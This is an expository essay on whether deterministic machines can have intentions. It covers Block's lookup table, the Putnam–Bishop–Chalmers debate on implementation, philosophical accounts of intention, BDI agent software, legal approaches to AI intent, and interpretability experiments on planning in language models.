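In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies. He imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. A judge types a sentence, and the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with it and types the next sentence in that conversation. When the judge replies, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three sentences,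 and so on. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block thought that all the intelligence it showed belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it, so two systems can behave alike in every possible test even if only one of them has a mind.

Some table would match this chess program move for move. Even if that table does not intend to win, it doesn't follow that the program has no such intention. That would follow only if systems with the same behaviour had the same mental states, and Block's example is a reason to reject this assumption. If the table has no intentions, it follows only that the behaviour does not guarantee them.

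In chess, researchers have worked out the best play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, more than 400 trillion positions in all, and stored the results in tables. A program with these tables can play such an endgame perfectly by looking up each move. Another program may find the same moves by generating the options, following each many moves ahead, and comparing where they lead. If anything in either program resembles pursuing a goal, it is the second program's search, and that search is real even though a table can give the same moves. Making the tables also took a vast calculation, just as people in Block's story had to think of all the sensible replies.

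The argument from tables does not depend on determinism. If a machine makes random choices, the table can list the probability of each possible output, and a device that picked outputs with those probabilities would match the machine.

Block's point also applies to people who readily credit machines with intentions. Behaviour cannot establish intentions any more than it can rule them out. A chatbot that talks fluently about its plans might in principle be producing the words in many different ways, and finding out which requires examining its internal workings.

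### Mapping a run onto a counter

Bishop's replay argument, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies", is meant to show that even what happens inside a computer is not enough for phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, such as what it is like to see red. It builds on an argument by Hilary Putnam, who in the 1960s had done much to establish functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever the system is made of. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued against the version of functionalism that identifies mental states with the states of a program, claiming that every ordinary physical object, including a rock, goes through the states of every finite machine.

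Until the lever's settings are fixed, the wheel has more than one possible future, because at every tick it may stay where it is or move on. Once they are fixed, only one path is left. Suppose the wheel starts at $q_1$, the lever is on for the first tick and off afterwards, and a counter next to the wheel adds 1 at every tick.

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | $q_1$ | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_3$ | $q_1$ | $q_2$ |
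| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If we read 0, 1 and 4 on the counter as $q_1$, 2 and 5 as $q_2$, and 3 as $q_3$, the counter goes through the same states as the wheel, in the same order. Bishop (2009) points out in *Why Computers Can’t Feel Pain* that the wheel needed such a reading too, since nothing about its physical positions makes one of them $q_1$ and another $q_2$.

A robot's computer is a much larger discrete-state machine, and the same procedure applies to it. Suppose that a robot has experiences simply because it runs the right program. If we record everything its sensors deliver during some period and hold those inputs fixed, its computer passes through a single sequence of states, and we can map the states of a big enough counter onto that sequence. If going through those states was sufficient for the robot's experiences, the counter has them too. Putnam argued that a rock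 can replace the counter. A rock is constantly exposed to signals from its surroundings, so its complete physical state is never the same twice, and its successive states can serve as the numbers. Experience would then be everywhere, including in rocks and clouds. Bishop finds that absurd, so he rejects the supposition that running a program is enough for experience.

This argument depends on determinism less than it appears to. Determinism guarantees that the recorded inputs would produce the same states again. But a machine that makes random choices also passes through one sequence of states each time it runs, and someone with a record of that sequence could map a counter onto it just as easily.

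David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a proper account of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. On his account, matching one run is not enough, because the system must also be one that would have gone into the right states if the inputs had been different. The counter fails this requirement because nothing in it corresponds to the lever. If someone had put the lever on between times 2 and 3, the wheel would have stayed at $q_2$, but the counter would still have gone on to 3, which the reading translates as $q_3$.

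Chalmers conceded that a machine with no inputs is easy to imitate, since a clock with a dial attached can do it. Inputs make imitation harder, because an object that never returns to an earlier state would need a separate state for every possible history of the lever. There are $2^n$ such histories after $n$ ticks. At one tick a second, the number passes $10^{80}$, the rough count of atoms in the observable universe, in less than five minutes. The wheel needs only three positions, because different histories can bring it back to the same position.

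### Whether the unused branches matter

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with a thought experiment about a robot that looks at a red square for the whole of the period in question. Its program contains many branches for other inputs, which it never enters with this input. Deleting one of these branches, so that the program can go only one way at that point, doesn't change the states the robot goes through. Once all the unused branches have been deleted, the program is a fixed sequence, as rigid as the counter. If the original robot had a vivid experience of red and the final one has none, the experience must have faded or vanished during the deletions, even though each one removed only code that was not being used. Bishop thinks it incredible that code the computer never runs could determine whether the robot experiences red.

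Bishop relies on the philosopher Tim Maudlin's principle that two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it. Placing an inert object beside a brain does not change what the person feels, and Bishop regards the unused branches as inert too.

Chalmers objected that the final robot has lost all sensitivity to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replied with a robot whose camera link breaks, so that its memory always holds the image of a red square. It no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program runs just as before, so he concluded that its experience stays the same. This shows that a system can stop sensing its surroundings and keep its experiences, as a hallucinating person does, but not that the unused branches make no difference to experience, because the robot with the broken link still has all of its branches.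 If someone wrote a different image into its memory, it would give a different report.

Ron Chrisley raised another difficulty at a conference in 2006. When a program reaches a branch, it runs a test, such as whether the number from the sensor is zero, and jumps to one place or another depending on the result. Deleting the unused branch also deletes the test. The original robot ran that test, so the two robots no longer have the same physical activity, and Maudlin's principle does not apply to them.

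In 2009, Bishop responded with an argument about compilers, the programs that translate what programmers write into instructions for a chip. If a program tests whether 11 is greater than 10, many compilers replace the test with a plain jump because the result is always true. Suppose engineers rig a robot so that the memory cell for its colour sensor always holds the value for red. A compiler that could detect this might also remove the program's test for red. If the test mattered to experience, what the robot felt would depend on which compiler its makers had used, which Bishop considers absurd.

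A compiler that knew every input in advance could do all the calculations itself and leave a program that only prints a stored list of results. That program is one line of Block's table. Anyone who agrees with Block that minds depend on how a system produces its behaviour already accepts that such a compiler could remove a mind. A compiler that removes a single test makes a smaller change of the same kind.

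Chrisley's talk, *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, drew the opposite lesson from Bishop's argument. If experience is computational, it depends partly on dispositions, meaning what a system would do in other circumstances, so researchers who look only at a brain's current activity will never find what corresponds to experience.

*On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* discusses a case that raises a problem for that position. An ordinary person stands beside a bomb so sensitive that the slightest vibration of the air may set it off. By luck, it never explodes. While she stands there, it is no longer true that each state of her brain would have led reliably to the usual next one, because the bomb might have gone off first. Yet she still seems to be conscious. A functionalist who relies on what would have happened has to explain why the bomb makes no difference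 to whether she is conscious.

The dispute about consciousness remains open, and it depends on whether what a system feels now can depend on what it would have done in other circumstances. Even if Bishop is right, his argument would not rule out conscious machines. He concludes that running a program is not enough by itself, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) leaves room for artificial systems with the right physical organization to be conscious.

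The appeal to what would have happened looks much less strained for intention. A traveller who intends to catch the noon train would take the bus to the station if her bicycle had a puncture, and would check the timetable if she heard of a delay. Usually nothing goes wrong and she does neither. But if she would have sat down by the broken bicycle and thought no more about the train, she did not really intend to catch it. Her unused responses are part of her commitment, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

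If Bishop's procedure removed those responses one at a time, it would gradually turn an intention into a routine that happened to end at the station, and the loss of the intention would not be puzzling. The counter never had an intention, because nothing could have led it to change course. Intending is therefore unlikely to consist only of going through the right sequence of states. A chess program does more than that, because it has a reply to each move its opponent might have made.

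This reply assumes that intentions are at least partly dispositions. Bishop's argument will still trouble someone who thinks that an intention is an inner event, a moment of resolve that causes the act, or that only conscious things can have intentions. Both views are claims about what an intention is, and neither follows from determinism.

### One machine, many computations

Putnam's argument allows readings so loose that a rock can compute anything. A more modest version uses real computing devices and takes into account what they would have done on other inputs. Bishop gives the example of a two-input gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND, because the output is true only if both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR, because the output is true if at least one input is.

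In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) goes further by letting each wire have its own convention. His device has a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions. The positions of each part can be labelled "true" and "false" in two ways, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ readings, and the device computes a different logical function under each. All eight readings hold for every combination of inputs, so Chalmers's demand does not exclude any of them. Stoica argues that the same freedom extends to whole computers, which carry out many computations at once, none of them the real one. He says there is therefore no definite answer to the question of what number a computer is thinking about.

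Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, sketch a proof of a related claim, that many physical systems can count as performing infinitely many computations. They start with a system that can run any program, provided that its starting state encodes both the program and the data. If we consider only the starting states that encode one particular program, the system counts as a machine for that program, and there are infinitely many programs to choose from. This claim is more modest than Stoica's. Each program has its own starting states, so the proof does not show that a single run is a run of every program at once.

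The worry also applies to intention, because an intention must be to do something in particular. Bishop imagines a chess program whose outputs control a strip of coloured lamps in an art exhibition, with one lamp for each square of the board. Does the program intend to take the queen, or to turn a lamp green? One could also read its scores in reverse, so that the moves it picks count as the ones it rates worst. On that reading, the program would be trying to lose.

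Some of these readings fit better than others once the program is playing someone. On the reversed reading, it wants to lose, yet it defends its king skillfully and keeps winning. The ordinary reading explains what it would do against openings it has never met. Bishop concedes that fewer readings remain consistent as a system becomes more complicated, but he denies that only one ever remains. He and Nasuto hold that what a program is doing depends on the people who use it. Whether connecting the program to a board, a camera or a pair of hands could settle which reading is correct is a question about meaning, of the kind John Searle made famous.

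Stoica's result does not depend on determinism. He extends it to analogue and quantum computers and to physical systems in general, and he needs a separate argument to exempt human minds. A gate that randomly gave the wrong output one time in a hundred would have the same eight readings as one that never failed.

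## What is an intention, and can a program be written to have one?

Premise 3 of the determinism argument claims that anything with intentions must be able to respond differently in indistinguishable situations. If so, philosophers who study intention should have noticed this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three forms of intention: planning to catch a train tomorrow, running with the intention of catching it, and catching it intentionally. Theories differ mainly over what connects these forms, and over how intention relates to belief and to judgements about what is good. Whether the person could have acted differently in exactly the same situation is not a main point of dispute. Philosophers may have taken that ability for granted, so it is worth checking whether the main accounts work without it.

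### What the main accounts require

Donald Davidson's 1963 account explains intentional action by the agent's reasons. Suppose a traveller runs along the platform because she wants to be in town by one and believes the noon train will get her there. Davidson held that she runs intentionally because this desire and belief together cause her to run. The causal link matters because people have reasons they don't act on. The traveller may also want exercise and believe that running is exercise, yet not be running for that reason.

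A desire or an intention can cause an action in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate. The intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention causes the shaking, but he does not shake intentionally. Philosophers call this causal deviance, and they disagree about whether anyone can say in general what the right way is. A machine could have the same problem. Suppose a robot's program selects a plan to stop outside room 12, but calculating the route overheats the processor, which shuts down just as the robot reaches the door. The plan caused the stop, but the instruction to stop never ran. An engineer could discover this from the robot's logs, so the robot may be an easier case than the nervous man.

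Davidson later accepted that people also intend things they have not begun, such as reviewing a book they have yet to open. In 1978 he described an intention as an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. None of this requires an ability to act differently in the same situation. In "Mental Events" (1970) he assumed that causes and effects fall under strict deterministic laws. On that assumption, if intentional actions have causes, they fall under such laws too, which counts against premise 3. Davidson would still have denied that a simple robot has intentions, because he thought that only a creature able to interpret the speech of others could have beliefs.

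In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. She did not define intentional action by an inner state that causes it. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully answer "I wasn't aware I was doing that". A man at a pump, asked why he is moving his arm, might say that he is working the pump, and that he is working the pump to fill the house's cistern. He knows what he is doing without having to infer it from watching himself.

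In *Intention*, Thompson (1998) explains this kind of knowledge with a comparison. A shopper fills a basket from a list, and a detective who follows him lists what is in the basket. If the list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper corrects the basket. A robot can have records of both kinds. If its map shows a clear corridor but its camera detects a ladder there, it should change the map. If its plan puts it in room 12 but it is in room 11, it should move to room 12.

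A robot that stores the chain of steps it is carrying out can also answer a series of "Why?" questions by reading back along the chain, without using its camera. It is less clear that the robot then knows what it is doing. Even for people, the condition that agents know what they are doing without observation is hard to state, since some tasks are very difficult to perform without perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Action* mentions that Anscombe saw this difficulty.

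Anscombe's definition of intentional action does not mention determinism. In a 1971 lecture, "Causality and Determination", she did argue that her freedom would be an illusion if processes outside her control fixed her bodily movements in advance. But that argument is about freedom, so it does not by itself support premise 3. A heavy smoker who lights a cigarette after breakfast can answer "Why?", and so meets the definition, whether or not she could have held off.

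Daniel Dennett's account is the easiest for a machine to satisfy. In 1971 he pointed out that one can predict a chess computer's behaviour from the physics of its circuits, from the design of its program, or from what a sensible player who wanted to win would do. He called the third method the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as rational predicts its behaviour reliably, and nothing more is needed. Treating the chess computer as wanting to win is useful because hardly anyone could predict its moves from its circuits. Saying that a lectern wants to stay put adds nothing to our predictions, since we already know that heavy furniture stays where it is.

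If Dennett is right, premise 3 is false, since determinism doesn't stop the intentional stance from working. But Block's lookup machine would be just as predictable from the intentional stance, so anyone who denies that it has a mind will want an account of intention that depends more on what happens inside the machine.

Michael Bratman objected that Davidson's 1978 account, which identifies intentions with judgements about what is desirable, could not explain choices between equally good options. If two trains suit a traveller equally well, she can settle on one without judging it more desirable. Weakening the judgement to "no less desirable" doesn't help, because she could judge each train no less desirable than the other, but she can't sensibly intend to catch both.

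In Bratman's own 1987 account, intentions are parts of plans. An intention commits a person to an action, as described earlier, and also gives her a starting point for further reasoning. Plans usually start incomplete, so once the traveller has settled on the noon train, she has to work out how to get to the station. Her intentions should also be consistent with each other and with her beliefs. Bratman thought that these habits help people get what they want over time, partly because they can't always stop to think when it is time to act.

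Some critics deny that consistency between intentions is a separate requirement of reason. Others doubt that Bratman's account covers spontaneous acts, such as waving to a friend. But each of his conditions concerns how an intention affects the person's other states and her actions, and none requires that she could have formed a different intention in exactly the same situation.

### Turning commitment into software

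In 1988 Bratman and two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack, published a design for artificial agents based on his account. The best-known attempt to state the idea in logic is Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment*, from 1990. Its central notion is the persistent goal, which a system gives up only under certain conditions. An agent has $p$ as a persistent goal if

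$$\text{GOAL}(\Diamond p) \;\wedge\; \text{BEL}(\neg p) \;\wedge\; \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(p) \vee \text{BEL}(\Box\neg p),\; \neg\text{GOAL}(\Diamond p)\big).$$

Here $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ will be true at some point, and $\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ never will be. So the agent has the goal that $p$ come true, believes that $p$ is not true yet, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ never will be.

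An agent intends to do something if it has the persistent goal of doing it immediately after believing that it is about to do it. The belief condition excludes lucky accidents. If a parcel slides off a robot outside the right door, the robot has not carried out an intention to deliver it.

*Cohen and Levesque*, an online overview from 1994, lists seven properties of intention that Cohen and Levesque took from Bratman's work. One is that agents keep track of whether they have succeeded and tend to try again if they fail. Another is that agents need not intend every side effect they expect. For example, a robot's records may show that a long route will drain its battery, but if the battery stayed full, the robot would not try again to drain it.

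A plain persistent goal is too rigid for most purposes. A robot with one would keep trying to deliver a parcel after the sender had cancelled the order, because the delivery would be neither complete nor impossible. Cohen and Levesque called this kind of commitment fanatical. They also defined a version that depends on a further condition, such as the sender still wanting the delivery. The agent can drop this kind of goal if it believes the condition no longer holds.

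Georgeff and Lansky's *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987) described a working program with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The program controlled a mobile robot, Flakey, in a mock space station, and could start acting on a plan before working out all its details. Programs of this kind became known as belief–desire–intention, or BDI, systems.

In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain why such a program needs to store intentions separately from beliefs and desires. Its beliefs are its information about its surroundings, and its desires are its objectives, which may conflict. With only these, the program could compare all its options again at every step, but the situation might change before it finished. If it instead chose a course of action once and always carried it through, it would sometimes continue with a plan that could no longer work. Storing the chosen course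 as an intention lets the program keep to it and reconsider only when something important changes.

Rao and Georgeff's main example was OASIS, an air-traffic system they were testing at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to 70 or 80 of these agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. The agent that scheduled landings kept to its chosen order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not arrive at its assigned time. A change in the wind alone did not make it reconsider the order.

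They call such a system "nondeterministic", meaning that at any moment it could do many things, such as asking an aircraft to slow down or to take a longer path. They draw these options as branches of a tree, and a selection function picks one. That function can be deterministic however many branches the tree has, so their use of the word doesn't support premise 3. The options are alternatives only in the weak sense that McCarthy's theory needs.

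### A delivery robot, step by step

A small robot could carry parcels around an office building using a simple form of Rao and Georgeff's cycle. On each pass, it lists the plans that would deal with any new events, adds the ones it selects to its intentions and carries out the next step. It then takes in new signals and removes any goals it has reached and any intentions it can no longer carry out. Every rule is fixed, including the rule for breaking ties. For the moment, "belief", "desire" and "intention" are only names for the contents of its three stores.

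| Time | New information | Intentions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2:40 | Order: parcel to room 12 by 2:50 | Deliver parcel; go by north corridor |
| 2:41 | Ladder blocks north corridor | Deliver parcel; go by south corridor |
| 2:42 | Order: toner to room 30 by 2:50 | Deliver parcel; go by south corridor |
| 2:47 | Someone in room 12 has taken the parcel | None |

At 2:40 the robot can reach room 12 in three minutes by the north corridor or five by the south, so it adopts the plan that uses the north corridor. A minute later it finds the ladder and can't go that way, so it drops its intention to use the north corridor. It keeps the intention to deliver the parcel, because the parcel is not yet in room 12 and another route exists. Having a delivery to make and no route is an event that requires a plan, so on the next pass the robot selects the south corridor, which will take six minutes from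 where it now stands.

The toner order then conflicts with the parcel delivery. Taking the toner to room 30 would take five minutes. If the robot delivered the parcel first, at 2:47, the toner would arrive at 2:52, two minutes late. If it took the toner first, it would reach room 30 at 2:47, and the four-minute trip from there to room 12 would make the parcel a minute late. The robot therefore rejects the order. If the toner had been due at 3:00, the robot would have accepted the order and gone to room 30 after delivering the parcel. At 2:47 a sensor in the tray detects that the parcel has gone, and the robot drops the goal because it has met it.

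If the toner order had reached an identical robot with no delivery to make, that robot would have accepted it. In the notation used earlier for a machine's output, with $i$ for the order,

$$\lambda(s, i) = \text{reject}, \qquad \lambda(s', i) = \text{accept},$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are states that differ in whether the robot already has the delivery among its intentions. On Bratman's account, this is one of the differences an intention should make. A deterministic machine can have it, because the two robots are in different states.

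If someone restored the robot's state from 2:40 and fed it the same signals with the same timing, it would reject the toner order again. According to premise 3, this shows that it never intended to deliver the parcel. If we added a noise source that sometimes made the robot abandon the parcel for the toner in exactly the same situation, it would meet premise 3's requirement but be less committed to the delivery than before.

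The designer chooses how committed the robot should be. Rao and Georgeff describe a "blindly committed" agent that rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. Such a robot would disregard the ladder and keep trying the north corridor. A "single-minded" agent drops a commitment when the relevant beliefs change, and an "open-minded" agent also drops one when its desires change, for example because the sender no longer wants the parcel delivered.

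### Is this only a model of an intention?

A critic can accept all of this and reply that the robot only models having an intention, just as a weather program models a storm without producing rain. The names of the three stores don't show that the robot has one. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, complained in 1976 about colleagues who called part of a program UNDERSTAND and then treated the name as an achievement. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still impressed.

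The robot does fairly well on McDermott's test. If we rename its intention store G0034, the contents of G0034 still keep the robot heading for room 12 after its route fails, start a search for another route and exclude the toner order. People who hold the functional view, that a state is an intention because of the role it plays, can cite this result. They can also answer the comparison with the storm. A simulated storm contains no wind or rain, so it isn't a storm, but a program that adds two numbers really does add them. If intention is more like addition, a state that plays the whole role of an intention is an intention. The weather program also only describes a storm somewhere else, while the robot's store controls the robot itself as it carries a real parcel.

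But these answers hold only if playing the role is enough, and no trace of the robot's program can establish that. Bratman described what intentions do in people, who have much else going on in their minds. Defenders of the functional view also have to say how much of the role is required. A thermostat keeps working towards 20 degrees, but it does not look for other means if the boiler fails. The robot does, but only in a list that its programmers wrote.

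The trace also doesn't show what makes the label "room 12" in the robot's memory refer to room 12, the kind of question John Searle pressed. It doesn't show that the robot has any goals of its own, since people gave it all of them, or that it has the first-person point of view that Lynne Rudder Baker thought an agent must have. These objections may be good, but they don't depend on determinism, since attaching a source of random noise to the robot would not help with any of them.

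The builders of these systems had more practical aims. Cohen and Levesque offered their principles as specifications for artificial agents, and said the principles also "approximate a theory of human action". Rao and Georgeff gave their program identifiable beliefs, desires and intentions partly to make it easier to build, check and maintain. They noted that a system could fit this description without storing the three separately. They also admitted that the ideal version of their design needed proof procedures that no computer could carry out, so their working systems used simple facts and a library of ready-made plans. A large language model has no store labelled "intentions", and researchers need experiments to find out whether anything inside it plays that role.

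### Treating AI systems as agents without intentions

Courts have to decide cases before philosophers agree on whether a program can have intentions. Much of the law depends on *mens rea*, the state of mind with which someone acted, and a company might try to escape liability by arguing that a program did the harm and that programs have no intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a way to prevent this. They assume that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. They do not base this assumption on determinism, and their arguments are mostly about its legal consequences.

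Their solution uses two methods that the law already applies to people and companies. The first is to ascribe an intention regardless of what was in anyone's mind, so courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to judge conduct by an outside standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done. In both cases, the people and companies that design or use the program are responsible. If the delivery robot knocked over a visitor on its way to room 12, a court could ask whether the company had taken reasonable care, without deciding whether the robot meant to do anything.

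Defamation is one example of why Ayres and Balkin think the law doesn't need to attribute intentions to programs. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This rule protects people who would otherwise be afraid to speak. Ayres and Balkin argue that programs don't need this protection, because the fear of being sued doesn't stop a program from expressing itself. If a language model invents a list of crimes that someone never committed, they would compare the model to a badly designed product and ask whether its makers were negligent. But a person who prompts a model for defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, does have an intention, and they would treat that intention as meeting the requirement of knowledge or reckless disregard.

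They treat copyright in a similar way. An American court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, but in their view a language model can't wilfully infringe anything. They would ask whether its makers took reasonable steps to stop it from copying, such as filtering its output, and would let the makers claim fair use only if they had.

What counts as reasonable care might depend on how persistently a system pursues goals. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure this by rating a system's purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, each from 0 to 4. By "volition" they mean action that a system starts itself, beyond what a prompt asks for. The average score places the system in one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer supervision. They stress that the levels are not claims about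 consciousness, and nobody has yet validated the test. Because the score is a plain average, a system that never started anything itself could score 0 for volition and 4 for everything else, average 3.2, and still reach the second-highest level.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would let courts go further by weighing a set of factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person. They cite experiments in which AI agents kept to goals and developed strategies, and they apply their approach to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. Such a ruling would not show that the chatbot had an intention in Bratman's sense. Tort law already treats someone who knows that his act is substantially certain to cause a result as if he had desired it, even if he hoped it wouldn't happen.

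## What have experiments found inside language models?

Unlike the delivery robot, a large language model has no plans written into it by programmers. Its developers choose the network's structure and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the next token of text well. More training then turns the network into an assistant. Researchers can't find out whether it has intentions just by asking it, because it has learned from a lot of text in which people talk about what they intend.

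Rhyming verse is a convenient test of whether a model plans ahead. A poet can choose the last word of a line first and write towards it, or start the line and look for a rhyme only at the end. Both methods can produce the same line, so researchers have to look inside the model to see which one it used.

### Reading a state and changing it

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. The model can use the activations of earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so whatever it computes about a rhyme at the end of one line remains available throughout the next.

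Researchers can train a probe, a simple program that predicts what the model will write later from its activations at one token. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the later text, but the model may not use that information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that outputs only the even numbers in order. A probe could probably predict many of its outputs in advance, though the task needs no planning.

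To find out whether the network uses a state, researchers have to change it. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer and token, one common method replaces it with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a list of numbers that stands for a concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. To find $v$ for a rhyme in "-ight", for example, they can average the activations for many lines with that rhyme and subtract the average for lines with another. They then let the model continue as usual. If the later text changes in the expected direction, the state at that point can influence it.

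Hanna and Ameisen count an internal state as planning only if it causes the model both to write a particular later word and to write earlier words that prepare for it. Their simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant". They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that usually stand for one concept. In the largest model they analysed, the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen-3, they found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote "an".

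When they switched such features off, the model became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the features by five where a model had wrongly given "a" the higher probability, "an" became much more likely. The changes made almost no difference where "a" was correct, probably because a model can get the more common article right by default. Only the 14-billion-weight model reliably wrote "an" when it should. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always wrote "a".

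Hanna and Ameisen report the same mechanism in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the verb depends on a number the model has not yet written. This is their reply to the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit and plans nothing. In both examples, the planning extends only one word ahead.

### A rhyme in place before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer-range case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how it did this, the researchers built a substitute for parts of the network, with 30 million features that were easier to interpret, and worked out which features had promoted which others. They then tested the resulting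 hypotheses by changing features in the original model.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line about "a powerful habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The original line contained "like a" because the "rabbit" features had promoted other features that are active before comparisons.

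The researchers also inserted a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the change had an effect only when made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases.

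Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They say their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. The strongest evidence comes from the experiments on the original model, because they don't rely on the substitute model being accurate.

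The researchers produced the carrot couplet by always taking the most probable token, so there was no random draw. Apart from the small rounding effects described earlier, the first line and the weights fixed the "rabbit" state, and that state helped to fix the words that followed. In the notation for deterministic machines, the output $\lambda(s, i)$ changed because the researchers had changed part of $s$. This matters for the determinism argument because it shows that a network can contain a state that represents an outcome and steers the network's steps towards it, even if every step is fixed.

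The delivery robot is also an example of this, but programmers wrote its plans, while the "rabbit" state came from training. A defender of premise 3 will deny that either the robot's plans or the "rabbit" state are intentions, because neither machine could have responded differently in the same situation.

A better reason to doubt that the model had an intention is that its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together. This looks more like having two rhymes in mind than having settled on one, and on Bratman's account, an intention mainly serves to settle what one will do.

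### Which models do this?

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that both pointed to the rhyme and influenced the words before it. The features for "habit" affected the model's output only when it was about to write that word, so it seems to have improvised.

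The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires an instruction containing the number 1. A feature for that "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the instruction. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, left out the instruction and failed the test. The model improvised on other tasks, and sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

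Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) drew a broader conclusion in *What's the plan?* after testing 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They changed the activations at a single token near the end of the first line of a couplet. Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

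To test whether the middle of a line set up the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply that word again. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the remaining text indicated that a rhyme was needed. Lines written under steering did about as well on this test as ordinary ones. The researchers call implicit planning a "universal mechanism".

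In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where a model stores the information. They ran each model on two first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. If the model then rhymed with the last word of the other line, it must have been using the copied activations. The table shows the share of 100 completions that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui copied all layers at once.

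| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of every family, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. The other models relied on the earlier rhyme word instead. In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They used only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too wide for the small sample to matter much.

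These results conflict less than they seem to. In most models, Maar and colleagues got their effect by changing the activations at the rhyme word, which may only make the network treat the first line as if it had ended in a different sound. The model could then write most of the second line with no target in place beforehand and retrieve the rhyme near the end. Hanna and Ameisen found this process in Qwen-3 models. As the second line neared its end, features that track the position in a line of verse directed attention back to the end of the first line and retrieved the rhyme.

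The deletion test suggests that the rhyme affects the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence of this effect in a different test. They steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme and had them finish two versions of the second line, one written under steering and one written for the old rhyme. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the words written under steering did little to make it more likely.

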